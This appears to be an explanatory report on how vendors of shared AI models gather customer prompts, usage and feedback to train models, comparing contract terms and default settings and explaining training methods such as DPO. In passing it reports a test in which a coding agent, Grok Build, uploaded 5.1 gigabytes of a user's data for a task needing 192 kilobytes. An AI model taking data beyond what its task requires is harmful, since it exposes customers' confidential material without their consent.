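# How customer data returns to shared AI models, and who answers for its effects

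## Vendors, deployers and the model they share

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence have never trained a model. They pay a vendor for access to one that it also serves to many other customers. Their use of the model produces data such as the questions people type, the model's answers, corrections, ratings and records of clicks. Some vendors train on part of this data and then serve the updated model to all their customers. One business's data can therefore change the output another receives, even if the two have never dealt with each other or are competitors.

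A contract can show that a vendor is allowed to train on its customers' data, but only the vendor's conduct, or its own account of that conduct, shows that it does. Showing that the training changed anything for another customer requires comparing how the model behaves with and without that data.

### A shop and its chatbot

Suppose an online shoe shop adds a chat window to its website so that shoppers can ask where a parcel is or whether they can return worn boots. The chat runs on a support product that many other shops also subscribe to. The vendor is the company that trains the model and supplies it to all of these shops. The shoe shop is the deployer, or customer, which uses the vendor's model in its own business. The shopper is the end user, who sees the shop's logo and often doesn't know which vendor supplies the model.

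Often another company sits between the vendor and the deployer. Intercom sells a support chatbot named Fin, and Sher's *Intercom AI Products*, a guide for customers' lawyers and security staff, lists the outside firms whose models may help run it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Intercom is a customer of those firms and a supplier to the shoe shop. It has recently become a full vendor too, with a family of models that it trains on Fin's conversations with customers' end users, as Doyle (2025) describes in *AI model training and fine-tuning*. Intercom starts from open-weight models, which their makers publish for anyone to download. Fin's main answering model came first from OpenAI and then from Anthropic, before Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* introduced an in-house replacement, Apex 1.0. The shop cannot choose which models Fin uses. Nor could it easily find out which open model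 Apex was built on, because Intercom declined to name it, according to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*.

Such double roles are common. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to identify relationships between about 9,700 organisations. They call an organisation "upstream" of another if it supplies something that the other's AI work materially depends on, and "downstream" if it receives something its own AI work depends on in this way. The same firm can be both, and feedback loops are common, such as when user data improves upstream models. They therefore prefer the term "network" to the usual "chain". Their documents leave out private deals, so the map can't reliably show how much customer data returns upstream.

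### One set of weights

A language model consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the results come closer to what the trainer wants, but answering a question does not change them. Twig's *Is Customer Data Used to Train AI*, a support-software company's plain-language explainer, makes the same distinction, noting that a model can process a shopper's message without learning anything from it.

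The model is a function *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the input text and *w* is the weights. Each customer chooses its own *x*, while the vendor chooses a single *w* for everyone who shares the model. If the vendor changes *w*, the shoe shop gets different answers to the same questions, even though the shop has changed nothing.

This also gives an exact meaning to a cross-customer effect, which is a change that one customer's data causes in what another customer receives. Suppose a vendor trains a model on conversations from hundreds of shops, including a shoe shop, and gets weights *w*. Without the shoe shop's conversations, the same training would have produced slightly different weights, *w*′. When a bicycle shop sends in some text *x*, the shoe shop's effect on the bicycle shop is the difference between *f*(*x*, *w*) and *f*(*x*, *w*′), averaged over the randomness in training and answering.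 Comparing the model before and after an update instead measures the combined effect of everything the vendor changed.

Nearly all of the vendors' own figures are before-and-after comparisons of this kind. Intercom reports that the share of issues Fin resolved for one large gaming customer rose overnight from 68% to 75% with the switch to Apex. Intercom picked the example, but it illustrates how widely a single change of model can take effect. Intercom's *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform* reports that Fin was resolving over two million issues a week, for companies as different as Atlassian and Riot Games. The next version, Apex 2.0, resolved 8.6% more than the first, according to Fin's product page, which credits a stronger base model and new training data. The figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from customers' conversations, let alone from any one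 customer's.

A model's behaviour can change even if its weights do not. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. One model was still offered under the same name a year later, but the advantage it gave founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. A provider can cause such a shift without changing the model's name, either by retraining or replacing the model or by adjusting its safety filters, default settings or the system that serves it.

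### What can happen to a customer's data

The chat window produces customer data, usage data and feedback. Customer data is the content that the shop and its shoppers put into the service, and usually the answers they get back. Usage data records how people use the service, including clicks, accepted suggestions, retries and error logs. Feedback is a judgment on an answer. A shopper may give it directly, with a rating or a correction, or the vendor may infer it from what the shopper does next. Fin includes a small model that classifies shoppers' replies as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither.

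At a minimum, the model uses this material once, to produce an answer. SiteSpeakAI's *Data handling and security* describes the usual arrangement for a small business's website. The software sends the visitor's message to a model maker together with the most relevant passages from the site owner's own pages, and the model composes a reply from both. This is not training in the strict sense, because the model's weights don't change, but vendors also use the word more loosely. SiteSpeakAI refers to the content "you train your bot on" and also promises never to use that content to train any AI model. Both statements can be true, because "training" the bot here means storing documents for it to look up. Intercom likewise invites customers to "train" Fin by giving it articles and instructions.

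A company may also store the material. Model makers often keep logs to check for abuse, and the IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, warns that these logs may contain users' content and that human moderators may read them. Storage exposes the shop to prying and theft. It also makes it possible to train a model on the material later, and only then could the material affect the answers anyone else gets.

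A vendor can use a customer's stored data to train a private fine-tune, a version of a model that serves only that customer. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, builds its revenue forecasts this way, from each account's own deal history. Kustomer's *AI Compliance FAQ* says that the company trains models to recognise what a shopper wants separately for each organisation, and that it does not use customer data for its "global" models. *Contracting for AI Model Training*, a note by the law firm Venable, says that private versions may cost more and may miss improvements that the shared model gains from other customers.

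In other cases, the vendor trains the shared model on customer data. HubSpot pools data from many accounts to train the models behind spam detection, email segmentation and predictions of whether a deal will close. Intercom does the same with Fin. The shoe shop's data can reach the bicycle shop through the model's weights only in this case, so only this case produces the effects discussed here. Contract terms and default settings determine whether a vendor may train on customer data, and vendors can use several methods to do so.

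Intercom's contracts forbid outside model makers, such as OpenAI, from keeping a shopper's question or training on it. Intercom itself keeps the conversation. It may also train Fin on it, after removing names and other identifiers, unless the shop has opted out or belongs to an excluded group. The training data typically includes the shop's help articles that Fin retrieved to answer the question. A shop owner who has read only that "third-party AI providers" do not train on customer data has therefore not been told whether Intercom does.

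Vendors that train shared models tend to offer reassurance about confidentiality. HubSpot states that its trained models do not contain or reproduce individual customers' data. Zendesk, another support-software company, removes identifiers before training models that other customers may use, and adds that its own models produce labels, so they cannot reproduce anyone's text. Even if all of this is right, one customer's data can still affect the model's results for another. A spam filter that has learned from a thousand accounts to treat a certain phrase as a sign of spam will send another account's honest message containing that phrase to the junk folder, even though no customer has seen another's records. Removing names does not prevent this, since what the filter learned never depended on them. On confidentiality, Venable notes that data without identifiers can still hold confidential or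 valuable information.

### Leaks

People who worry about shared AI services often fear simply that one customer will see another's records. In the best-documented case, which involved no learning by the model, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to the software that fetched user information from a temporary store, or cache. Requests from many users shared a pool of connections. If the system cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next person to use that connection could receive it. The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

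A similar problem affected business customers in 2025. Asana, which makes project-management software, found a bug in the server that connects its data to AI chat tools. The bug could have shown one organisation's information to users in another (UpGuard, 2025). TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* puts the exposure at about a month.

A leak sends a particular record to the wrong person, and a software repair stops it. Learning from customer data can change a model's behaviour without passing any record to anyone, and the effect lasts as long as the weights do. HubSpot tells customers who opt out that it cannot delete data they have already contributed from models it has already trained. Learning can also expose records, because a model can memorise passages of its training data and reproduce them, which is the danger Venable's lawyers are mainly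 concerned with. If a shared model reproduced the shoe shop's unpublished price list for a visitor to the bicycle shop, it would look just like a leak, but the list would have come from the weights, so repairing a cache would not stop it.

It can be hard to tell from outside which of these has occurred. In June 2026 some users of Anthropic's Claude reported answers that seemed to belong to other people's requests. cside's *AI API security* (2026) collected the reports, but the evidence is thin because it consists of screenshots and users' accounts, cside sells monitoring software, and Anthropic had logged only "elevated errors" and had not confirmed any exposure. The post's advice to log requests and responses is sounder, because without a log a customer cannot distinguish a misdirected answer from one that the model made up.

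### Accountability and liability

European data-protection law defines two of the roles in the chain. The controller decides why and how personal data is used, and the processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. SiteSpeakAI applies the terms in the standard way: the website's owner is the controller, SiteSpeakAI is the processor, and the model makers are subprocessors, who work for the processor. These roles fit a model that only answers questions, but they fit less well once a vendor wants the data for its own purposes. IAPP's *Can processors use data to train AI, improve products* treats that as the point where problems begin. The roles also apply only to personal data, so they don't cover a returns policy, even though a model can learn from one.

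Accountability also needs to be separated from liability. Accountability means having to explain what happened and put it right. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's account, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator or an injured person, that can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. Liability is the narrower matter of who must by law pay for the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so lose sight of the duty to answer.

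Suppose Fin tells a customer of the shoe shop that she can return boots within sixty days, because that is common among the shops whose conversations it learned from, but this shop allows only thirty. She complains to the shop, which may have to refund her but cannot explain the answer because it has never seen the training data. The vendor might be able to explain it, but she has no dealings with the vendor. The shops Fin learned from do not know that anything has happened. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), one reason accountability fragments in AI supply chains is that a company may not know it has created a risk. *Position is Power* (2025) uses an existing term, the "accountability horizon", for the point beyond which each party cannot see the rest of the chain.

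Contracts also divide responsibility. Under Intercom's terms, as Sher describes them, the customer must give Fin suitable content and instructions and test it before launch, while Intercom is responsible for any breach of the data-processing agreement (the contract on how it may handle personal data) that an outside model maker causes. But a test before launch covers only the model's weights at that time. Facchini's complaint about audits applies here too, because the firm that must answer for the system does not control when the model changes. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful about tracing a harm to its source when many people have built a system, which they regard as a technical challenge that engineers can address.

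That hope depends on there being something to trace, so the first question is what passes from one customer to another through a model they share, and how much. The second is who is responsible for the effects when the customer who suffers them, the customer whose data caused them and the vendor that trained the model are three different parties.

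## What contracts and default settings let vendors take

A vendor's right to train a shared model on its customers' data usually comes from its contract with them, but rarely from a single clause. A business that subscribes to a software service accepts a main agreement, a data-processing agreement, extra terms for particular features and a set of policies. The vendor's help pages describe settings that determine how some of those terms apply. A vendor can plainly promise in one document not to train on customer data and still have a way to do so under another.

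Several of the companies discussed below also say publicly that they use this right, but their announcements do not measure how one customer's data changed what another customer received.

### The clauses that permit training

Customers can keep full ownership of their data and still have agreed to let a vendor train AI models on it, because a licence is permission to use something that belongs to someone else. GitHub, which hosts software projects and belongs to Microsoft, changed its terms for Copilot, its AI coding assistant, in April 2026. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, the company tells users that they still own their content, their prompts and the suggestions Copilot gives them. Under the same terms, users who don't opt out grant GitHub and its affiliates a licence to train AI models on those prompts and suggestions.

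Confidentiality clauses can be just as weak a barrier. Atlassian sells Jira, for tracking a team's work, and Confluence, for writing shared documents. Its *Customer Agreement* (2026) treats customer data as confidential and lets Atlassian use confidential information only to meet its obligations and exercise its rights under the agreement. One of those rights is to process customer data for the purposes listed in a schedule to the data-processing agreement, which include improving Atlassian's products for customers in general. The confidentiality clause would stop Atlassian from giving the shoe shop's documents to the bicycle shop, but it does not stop any training that the schedule allows.

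A clause about "improving the service" is harder to interpret. Atlassian's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) let Atlassian process customer data to provide and improve its products "for Customer". That could mean work on the customer's own account, or training a better shared model, which would also benefit the customer. Atlassian's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) removes the ambiguity by changing the phrase to "for Customer only". But it also adds a clause that lets Atlassian use de-identified and aggregated customer data to improve its products "generally". A customer who compared only the two versions of the original clause would conclude that its protection had grown and miss the new permission.

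Much then depends on what "de-identified" means. Atlassian's definition covers customer data that nobody could reasonably link to an individual "data subject", the legal term for the person whom data is about, so it protects businesses only incidentally. If the shoe shop keeps a page listing the wholesale prices it pays and the date it plans to open a second warehouse, that page may meet the definition before Atlassian removes anything, because it names nobody. Atlassian must also aggregate the data, which may give the shop some protection, but the definition sets no minimum number of customers whose data Atlassian must combine.

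The data-processing agreement also requires Atlassian to follow the customer's "documented instructions", which include the agreement itself and the customer's settings. A customer who signs and never opens the settings page has therefore, under the agreement, instructed Atlassian to process its data according to the defaults.

Many contracts treat feedback separately. If a customer sends Atlassian feedback or suggestions about its products, Atlassian may use them "without restriction or obligation". This raises little concern when a customer suggests a new button, but customers of an AI product can also give feedback by rating an answer, and the rating means little without the conversation around it. In one of Anthropic's contracts for schools, one clause bars training on customer content and another lets the company use feedback about its services. A rated conversation could fall under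 either. Anthropic settles the question for its business products in *Is my data used for model training?*, which explains that it does not train on business customers' data by default, but that when someone clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, it stores the entire conversation and may use it for training.

A vendor's promise not to share data with third parties may still let it share data with affiliates. GitHub promises not to give prompts or suggestions to outside model providers for their own training, but it may share them with affiliates, including Microsoft, which may use them to develop AI. GitHub says a user's opt-out and the protections for enterprise customers still apply after an affiliate receives the data.

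Finally, vendors can change their terms, including any promise not to train on customer data. Atlassian does so by posting the new terms on its website, and must make commercially reasonable efforts to post them thirty days before they take effect. For paying customers, a change normally takes effect at the next order or renewal, but Atlassian can apply it sooner if the law requires it or if it reflects new or updated product features. If a customer objects to an early change, its only remedy is to cancel within thirty days and recover the unused part of its fee.

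### Atlassian before and after 17 August 2026

Before Atlassian changed its terms, its *AI Terms* (2025) barred the company from using "Input" or "Output" to train or improve its AI features across customers. Input meant anything a user gave an AI feature, and output meant whatever the feature returned. These terms overrode the rest of the agreement in a conflict, but they did not cover material that nobody had put into an AI feature. For that material, customers depended on the words "for Customer" in the data-processing agreement. Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs*, written before the change, state that the company then used such data only to improve each organisation's own experience.

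Atlassian gave customers several months' notice of the new policy. According to its *Data practices built for responsible AI*, it began adding new controls to their accounts on 16 April 2026, finished on 19 May and left ninety days for customers to review them. The new data-processing agreement and updated AI terms took effect on 17 August. In the current version of the page, Atlassian writes "We use metadata and in-app data" to improve products for all customers, which makes this a stated practice as well as a permission.

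"In-app data" is what people write in the products, including the text of Confluence pages, comments on Jira tasks and the names of custom emoji. "Metadata" ordinarily means data about data, such as the date and size of a file. Atlassian's *What types of data does my organization contribute?* defines it more broadly, in two parts. One part, "content attributes", consists of measurements and labels derived from the customer's material, such as how readable a page is, how similar two pages are, when a project phase ends and whether a task looks like sales work. Atlassian promises that the attributes it uses for all customers will not reveal health, location, workforce or financial data.

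The other part, "common patterns", consists of actual words that Atlassian extracts from search queries and results, from configuration items such as the names of custom fields, and from prompts and responses in Rovo Chat, its AI assistant. Its examples include the search phrase "vacation policy" and the chat prompt "Recap team activity". The 2025 terms would have made it hard to use such phrases to improve Rovo for everyone, because they treated prompts as inputs and responses as outputs.

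Atlassian keeps only phrases that are common across customers and omits rare ones that may be unique to one organisation. If the filter works as described, it limits what any single customer can contribute through this channel, so a product's code name that appears only in the shoe shop's prompts should never reach the shared pool. Atlassian does not say how many customers must use a phrase before it counts as common. It also describes the filter as an extra step for common patterns, so it is less clear how far content attributes could reflect the habits of one very large customer.

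An Atlassian customer's plan determines how much data contribution it can refuse. In-app data contribution is on by default for Free and Standard and off for Premium and Enterprise, but an administrator on any plan can change the setting. Metadata contribution is on by default for all four plans, and only Enterprise customers can turn it off. Atlassian's *Data contribution settings* states explicitly that Premium customers cannot. A Premium customer can therefore withhold all its documents, but cannot stop Atlassian from extracting common phrases from its employees' conversations with Rovo.

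Several smaller rules in the Atlassian FAQs could catch out a careful administrator:

- The highest active plan in an organisation sets the defaults for all its products, even if that plan is a free trial. A company with Standard Confluence and Premium Jira gets the Premium defaults.
- A company that moves from Enterprise to a cheaper plan loses the right to withhold metadata. Atlassian turns the contribution on after giving notice and thirty days to review the settings.
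- Turning off the AI features does not stop the contribution of data, because the two settings are independent.
- A company with several Atlassian organisations has to check the settings of each one separately.
- What Atlassian learns from one product may improve another, so data from Jira can affect Confluence.

Atlassian excludes organisations associated with government entities, customers with arrangements for US health-privacy law and certain financial firms from data contribution. It also takes no data from its Data Center products or from cloud products that do not yet have a contribution setting, such as Trello and Loom. A company that uses Data Center products alongside an Atlassian cloud plan or trial is still subject to the rules for its cloud data. Atlassian has said it will notify customers as settings for more products become available.

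End users don't make any of these choices. Under the Atlassian agreement, "users" include a customer's own customers when they interact with a product. If the shoe shop runs its help desk on Jira Service Management, a shopper's complaint becomes the description of a task, which counts as in-app data. The shop's administrator decides whether to contribute it. The shop must also make all the disclosures and obtain all the consents that Atlassian's use requires. A shop that never reviewed the settings may not know that this duty now covers a use that benefits other companies.

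Atlassian gives examples of how it may use the data. It may train its search models on keywords that are common across customers. It also wants Rovo to interpret abbreviations better, so that "ML" means machine learning to a software team and maximum load to a manufacturer. If Rovo learned this from many manufacturers' documents, a new manufacturing customer would get a different answer because of them. The new customer would probably welcome this cross-customer effect, but the example is only the vendor's illustration, with no comparison results to support it. Atlassian may keep common patterns for up to seven years, though it promises to remove other contributed data and retrain models after a customer opts out.

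### How the defaults compare

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all appear to train on users' chatbot conversations by default, and some keep the conversations indefinitely, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) by King, Klyman and colleagues. The paper compares the six American developers' privacy policies, using a coding scheme based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. The word "appear" is needed because the paper examines only what the policies permit and disclose. It covers consumer products more than the contracts that deployers sign.

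Anthropic had changed its consumer policy that same year. Its earlier consumer terms ruled out training on material that was not publicly available, except feedback and content flagged for safety review. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025), published in August, announced that users of the Free, Pro and Max plans could choose whether to let the company train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude. For those who agreed, Anthropic extended data storage from thirty days to five years. The company describes this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may use the data unless the user disables the setting. The change did not affect business services or the API, through which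 other companies build Claude into their products.

GitHub divides its customers in a similar way. Since 24 April 2026 it has trained on data from the Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out, and it excludes the Business and Enterprise plans. The data includes prompts, the suggestions a programmer accepts or modifies, the code around the cursor, file names, project structure and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub promises not to train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning code in storage. But when a programmer uses Copilot on a private project, Copilot processes some of that code, and GitHub may train on it. A small company that reads only that GitHub does not train on private repositories could easily miss this.

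Some business software vendors train AI models on their paying customers' data by default. Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer relationships, uses the data to train "global predictive AI models". Semjonova reports in *Salesforce's New AI Data Setting Sparks Debate Over What Customers Agreed To* that Salesforce's Spring 2026 release let customers turn this off themselves, where previously they had to submit a support request. HubSpot also has training on by default, and a "Super Admin", one of the account's most senior administrators, must turn it off. HubSpot automatically excludes accounts that have turned on its Sensitive Data feature, and they cannot opt in.

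| Vendor | Plan | Data covered | Default | Who can switch it off | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google | Consumer chatbots, as of 2025 | Chats | On | The user | Business customers |
| OpenAI and Google | Business plans | Business customers' data | Off unless the customer opts in | Already off | – |
| Anthropic | Free, Pro, Max | Chats and coding sessions | On unless disabled; users must make a selection | The user | Incognito chats; files reached through connectors, unless copied into the chat |
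| Anthropic | Business plans and API | Prompts and answers | Off, apart from feedback | Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can disable rating buttons | – |
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro, Pro+ | Prompts, suggestions, code in use, ratings | On | The user | Enterprise-owned repositories; stored private code |
| GitHub Copilot | Business, Enterprise | Prompts, suggestions, code in use | Off | Already off | – |
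| Salesforce | Eligible customers | Customer data | On | The customer, in Setup | Government Cloud |
| HubSpot | All accounts | Customer data | On | Super Admin | Accounts with Sensitive Data turned on |
| Atlassian | Free, Standard | Metadata | On | Nobody | Government, health-privacy and some financial customers |
| Atlassian | Free, Standard | In-app data | On | Administrator | Same |
| Atlassian | Premium | Metadata | On | Nobody | Same |
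| Atlassian | Premium | In-app data | Off | Already off; administrator can turn it on | Same |
| Atlassian | Enterprise | Metadata | On | Administrator | Same |
| Atlassian | Enterprise | In-app data | Off | Already off; administrator can turn it on | Same |

Semjonova observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have moved towards training on business data only when the customer opts in, which makes Salesforce look like an exception. Judging by HubSpot and Atlassian, the difference may lie partly in the kind of company. Makers of general-purpose language models mostly don't train on business data by default, while some business software companies use it by default to train smaller models for search, prediction or spam detection. As with Intercom, a customer that checks the policy of the company behind a product's large model learns little about the policy of the company that sells the product.

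### What an opt-out leaves open

A customer that opts out, or whose plan excludes it from the start, can still supply training data in other ways, and the rating button is the easiest to overlook. When an employee clicks thumbs-down on Claude's bad summary of a supplier's contract, Anthropic stores the whole conversation, including any pasted text, for up to five years. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's and the customer's identities before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations, but these measures do not remove a confidential price from the pasted text. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can disable the buttons across the organisation with the "Rate chats" setting.

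Safety review is another exception. Anthropic's consumer guidance, *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), explains that the company may use flagged conversations to improve its detection of rule-breaking, including by training models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy. The guidance lists this use separately from the user's choice about improving Claude. Users benefit from good detection, because a poor detector blocks harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. But the exception also means that conversations from people who refused training can affect what the service allows other people to do. Anthropic's consumer terms before the 2025 change already contained an exception for flagged material and another for feedback.

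Some businesses give their data willingly. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a scheme that lets organisations allow Anthropic to train on their sessions with Claude Code, its coding tool. The scheme covers only Claude Code sessions that run through Anthropic's own API. An authorised administrator joins on behalf of the whole organisation, and Anthropic informs the members. An employee hired after enrolment may therefore contribute to a shared model without having taken part in the decision. An organisation can leave at any time, but Anthropic keeps the data it has received for up to two years.

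Employees can also bypass their employer's contract by accident. The business terms cover only accounts under the business plan. If a programmer works on company code with a personal Copilot Pro account, or pastes a company document into a personal Claude account, the consumer terms and the programmer's own settings apply. GitHub excludes data from enterprise-owned repositories, which should protect some large employers, but a small firm whose code sits in a programmer's personal account does not get this protection.

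In response, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for university code only through the university's own Business or Enterprise licences. Staff may use a personal plan only if they have turned training off and obtained written approval in advance. The rule is sensible, but the university depends on staff to follow it because each person controls the training setting on their own account.

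An administrator can also turn off the wrong setting. HubSpot has separate settings for AI training and "data enrichment", and turning off one leaves the other on. Opt-outs tend to apply only from the day the customer makes them. GitHub stops collecting data from that point, and Salesforce receives no new data but keeps what it has for up to thirty days. A customer that wants to keep its data out of a shared model altogether is therefore much better off acting during the review period before a policy takes effect than opting out a year later.

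### The case for pooling, and the objections

The vendors mainly argue that a model trained on many customers' data works better for all of them. This is easy to believe for some tasks, such as spam detection. A spammer may send the same message to hundreds of HubSpot accounts, and any one account's data contains too little of the pattern to train a model to detect it. Atlassian argues that "richer, more diverse" data will improve its AI features, and Anthropic expects gains in coding and reasoning as well as more accurate safety systems.

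Before extending training to its customers' data, GitHub trained on data from Microsoft employees. It reports that programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages, and it infers that data from a wider range of people would help with a wider range of work. That is plausible, but the announcement includes no figures, and programmers sometimes accept code that later proves faulty. The result also doesn't show how much any single contributor mattered.

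Pooling also gives customers a reason to opt out. HubSpot and GitHub let customers who opt out keep their AI features, so they still get a model trained on other customers' data. Each customer can reason that sharing its own data makes almost no difference to the model but exposes the customer to some risk. If every customer reasoned that way, there would be no pool. This gives vendors a motive to turn contribution on by default, and may help explain why Atlassian makes metadata contribution compulsory on most plans. The arrangement isn't necessarily fair to every contributor. A company with unusually good data may lose by pooling it, because its competitors use the improved model too.

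Customers have objected mainly to the way they found out. Some Salesforce users were angry to learn of the training from a new switch in their settings, and one told Semjonova that the company had not communicated it properly. They also worried that Salesforce holds more confidential material than a social network does. Francis Pindar, a Salesforce architect, replied that the practice had existed for years and was in the contract every customer accepts, though "almost nobody reads it". Another customer, Andrew Russo, traced the terms back to 2018 and argued that businesses had opted in by using particular AI features. A Salesforce spokesperson said customer data remained subject to the company's confidentiality and security commitments.

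Both sides may be right about the facts, since Salesforce had disclosed the practice and many customers did not know about it. The new switch let customers refuse without contacting support, and it also drew attention to the default. Pindar concluded that the defaults favour Salesforce and that customers are solely responsible for protecting themselves. Doing so is harder for a small shop than for a bank with a legal department.

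Atlassian's customers also complain about price, because only the most expensive plan lets them withhold metadata. Atlassian says it removes identifying information and discards uncommon phrases before using the data for everyone. If those safeguards work, a Premium customer gives up little. But the customer cannot check that they work, and would have to pay for the most expensive plan to avoid relying on them.

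### Rules for public bodies

Governments can insist on terms that a small business cannot. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It directs federal agencies to include contract terms that permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public data the agency enters, or the resulting outputs, to further train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. At Salesforce and HubSpot, by contrast, the vendor may train on customer data until the customer objects.

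Some vendors have built similar limits into their products. Salesforce does not turn on data sharing for its Government Cloud, and Atlassian excludes any organisation associated with a government entity. Vendors differ in how they treat schools. Atlassian includes educational institutions in its programme, even government-run ones, and gives them the same defaults as businesses on the same plan. A public school on the Standard plan therefore contributes both metadata and in-app data unless an administrator turns the in-app setting off. The federal memorandum binds federal agencies, so it does not cover local schools. The training ban in Anthropic's contract for schools comes from the vendor's own terms.

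The memorandum protects agency data and results, but this may not clearly cover what vendors derive from data, which they increasingly want. An agency could reasonably regard a phrase from its employees' prompts as its own data, and a vendor could reply that thousands of customers use the phrase, so it no longer belongs to any of them. It is even less clear whether a readability score or a label such as "sales work item" counts as the agency's data. An agency, or any other customer with the power to negotiate, can avoid the dispute by stating in the contract that the ban also covers metadata, feedback and anything else the vendor derives from the customer's data.

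## How usage and feedback become training

Suppose the programmer who maintains the shoe shop's website works in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. As she writes the rule for returned boots, the editor suggests a line setting the limit at sixty days. She ignores it and types thirty. The shop's settings let Cursor train on her work, so this rejection may eventually change what the editor suggests to a programmer at the bicycle shop.

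Cursor must first record what she did, check that it may use the record and decide whether to include it in training. It must then turn the record into a signal that a training program can use, update the weights, test the new model and release it. Information about the shop is lost during these steps, and the bicycle shop could receive at most what is left.

### From the editor to the training set

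To learn from the refusal, a vendor needs the suggestion, the code around it and a record of what the programmer did next. JetBrains (2025), which also makes code editors and trains its own models, says that anonymous usage statistics show how people use a feature but not how well its AI performs on real tasks, so it also asks customers for edit histories, prompts and responses. This log is the fullest record the vendor will have of the interaction. In the example, it could contain the programmer's account, the file name, the shop's code and the thirty-day rule.

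A log can also hold far more than the task requires. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a test in which Grok Build, a coding tool from SpaceX's AI unit, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. It remained unclear whether anyone had looked at the data or trained on it.

The next step is a consent filter, which in Cursor is a setting called Privacy Mode. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may store and train on code, prompts, snippets and the user's actions in the editor when Privacy Mode is off, but trains on none of this when it is on. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from turning it off, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. JetBrains similarly turns detailed data collection off by default for companies, but on by default for non-commercial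 licences.

The filter depends on which customer each record came from, so the shop's records must remain identifiable as the shop's at least until this point. It then removes all the records of the customers it excludes. The remaining data over-represents individuals and firms with Privacy Mode off, although the model trained on it also serves everyone else.

Data that passes the filter can be used more widely than the customer expects. Before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), the two companies had already trained a model together, Grok 4.5. Its training data included trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Cursor that recorded developers working with AI agents, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*. Cursor recommends the model for finance and legal work as well as programming, so lawyers may use a model trained partly on records of how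 programmers work.

A privacy setting in one product may not cover another. Cursor's help page addresses whether Privacy Mode stops xAI from training on data from Grok Bot, an AI agent that Cursor helped develop, but the only answer given is that Grok Bot "runs on a separate product surface with its own data flows". The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports an internal inquiry around the time of Grok Bot's launch, but the inquiry's existence does not establish that any confidential data had reached SpaceX.

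Vendors describe the removal of personal details only in general terms. JetBrains uses "filtering, anonymization, and strict access controls" to keep sensitive information out of training. Such a filter would probably leave the thirty-day rule in place, because the rule identifies nobody. Deleting the account number as well would protect the shop's identity but make its records harder to find later. JetBrains keeps detailed data for a year and says it will provide a way to request its removal, but warns that it may keep using a model after deleting the data that trained it.

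The vendor then selects which records to use, and this selection gives some users much more influence than others. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used heart reactions from people who talk to Meta's chatbot. Users put a heart on about one message in a thousand, but the researchers built a training set of a million examples in which one in ten had a heart. A message with a heart was therefore over a hundred times as likely to enter the set as a message without one. Hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so people who used the chatbot for those purposes had more influence than people who asked it for a spreadsheet formula.

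### Four ways to learn from a record

The simplest method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The trainer gives the model a request with a good answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. If Cursor treated the programmer's own line as the good answer, the model would learn to write thirty. Of the four methods, this one keeps the most of what the customer wrote, so it is the most likely to carry one shop's rule into another shop's code.

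A vendor can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge an answer. The reward model then scores the first model's answers during training, including answers to questions that no customer asked. This process passes customers' preferences to other customers more than their text. Meta's team trained a reward model on users' heart reactions.

Direct preference methods skip the second model and adjust the first one straight from people's choices. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It needs two answers to the same request, one of which people preferred, and it minimises this loss:

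*L* = −log σ( *β* × [ log( π(*a* | *x*) / π₀(*a* | *x*) ) − log( π(*b* | *x*) / π₀(*b* | *x*) ) ] )

- *x* is the request, *a* is the preferred answer and *b* is the other answer.
- π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *a* to request *x*. It depends on the weights, which training changes.
- π₀(*a* | *x*) is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before training.
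- *β* is a positive number that the trainer chooses. A larger *β* keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
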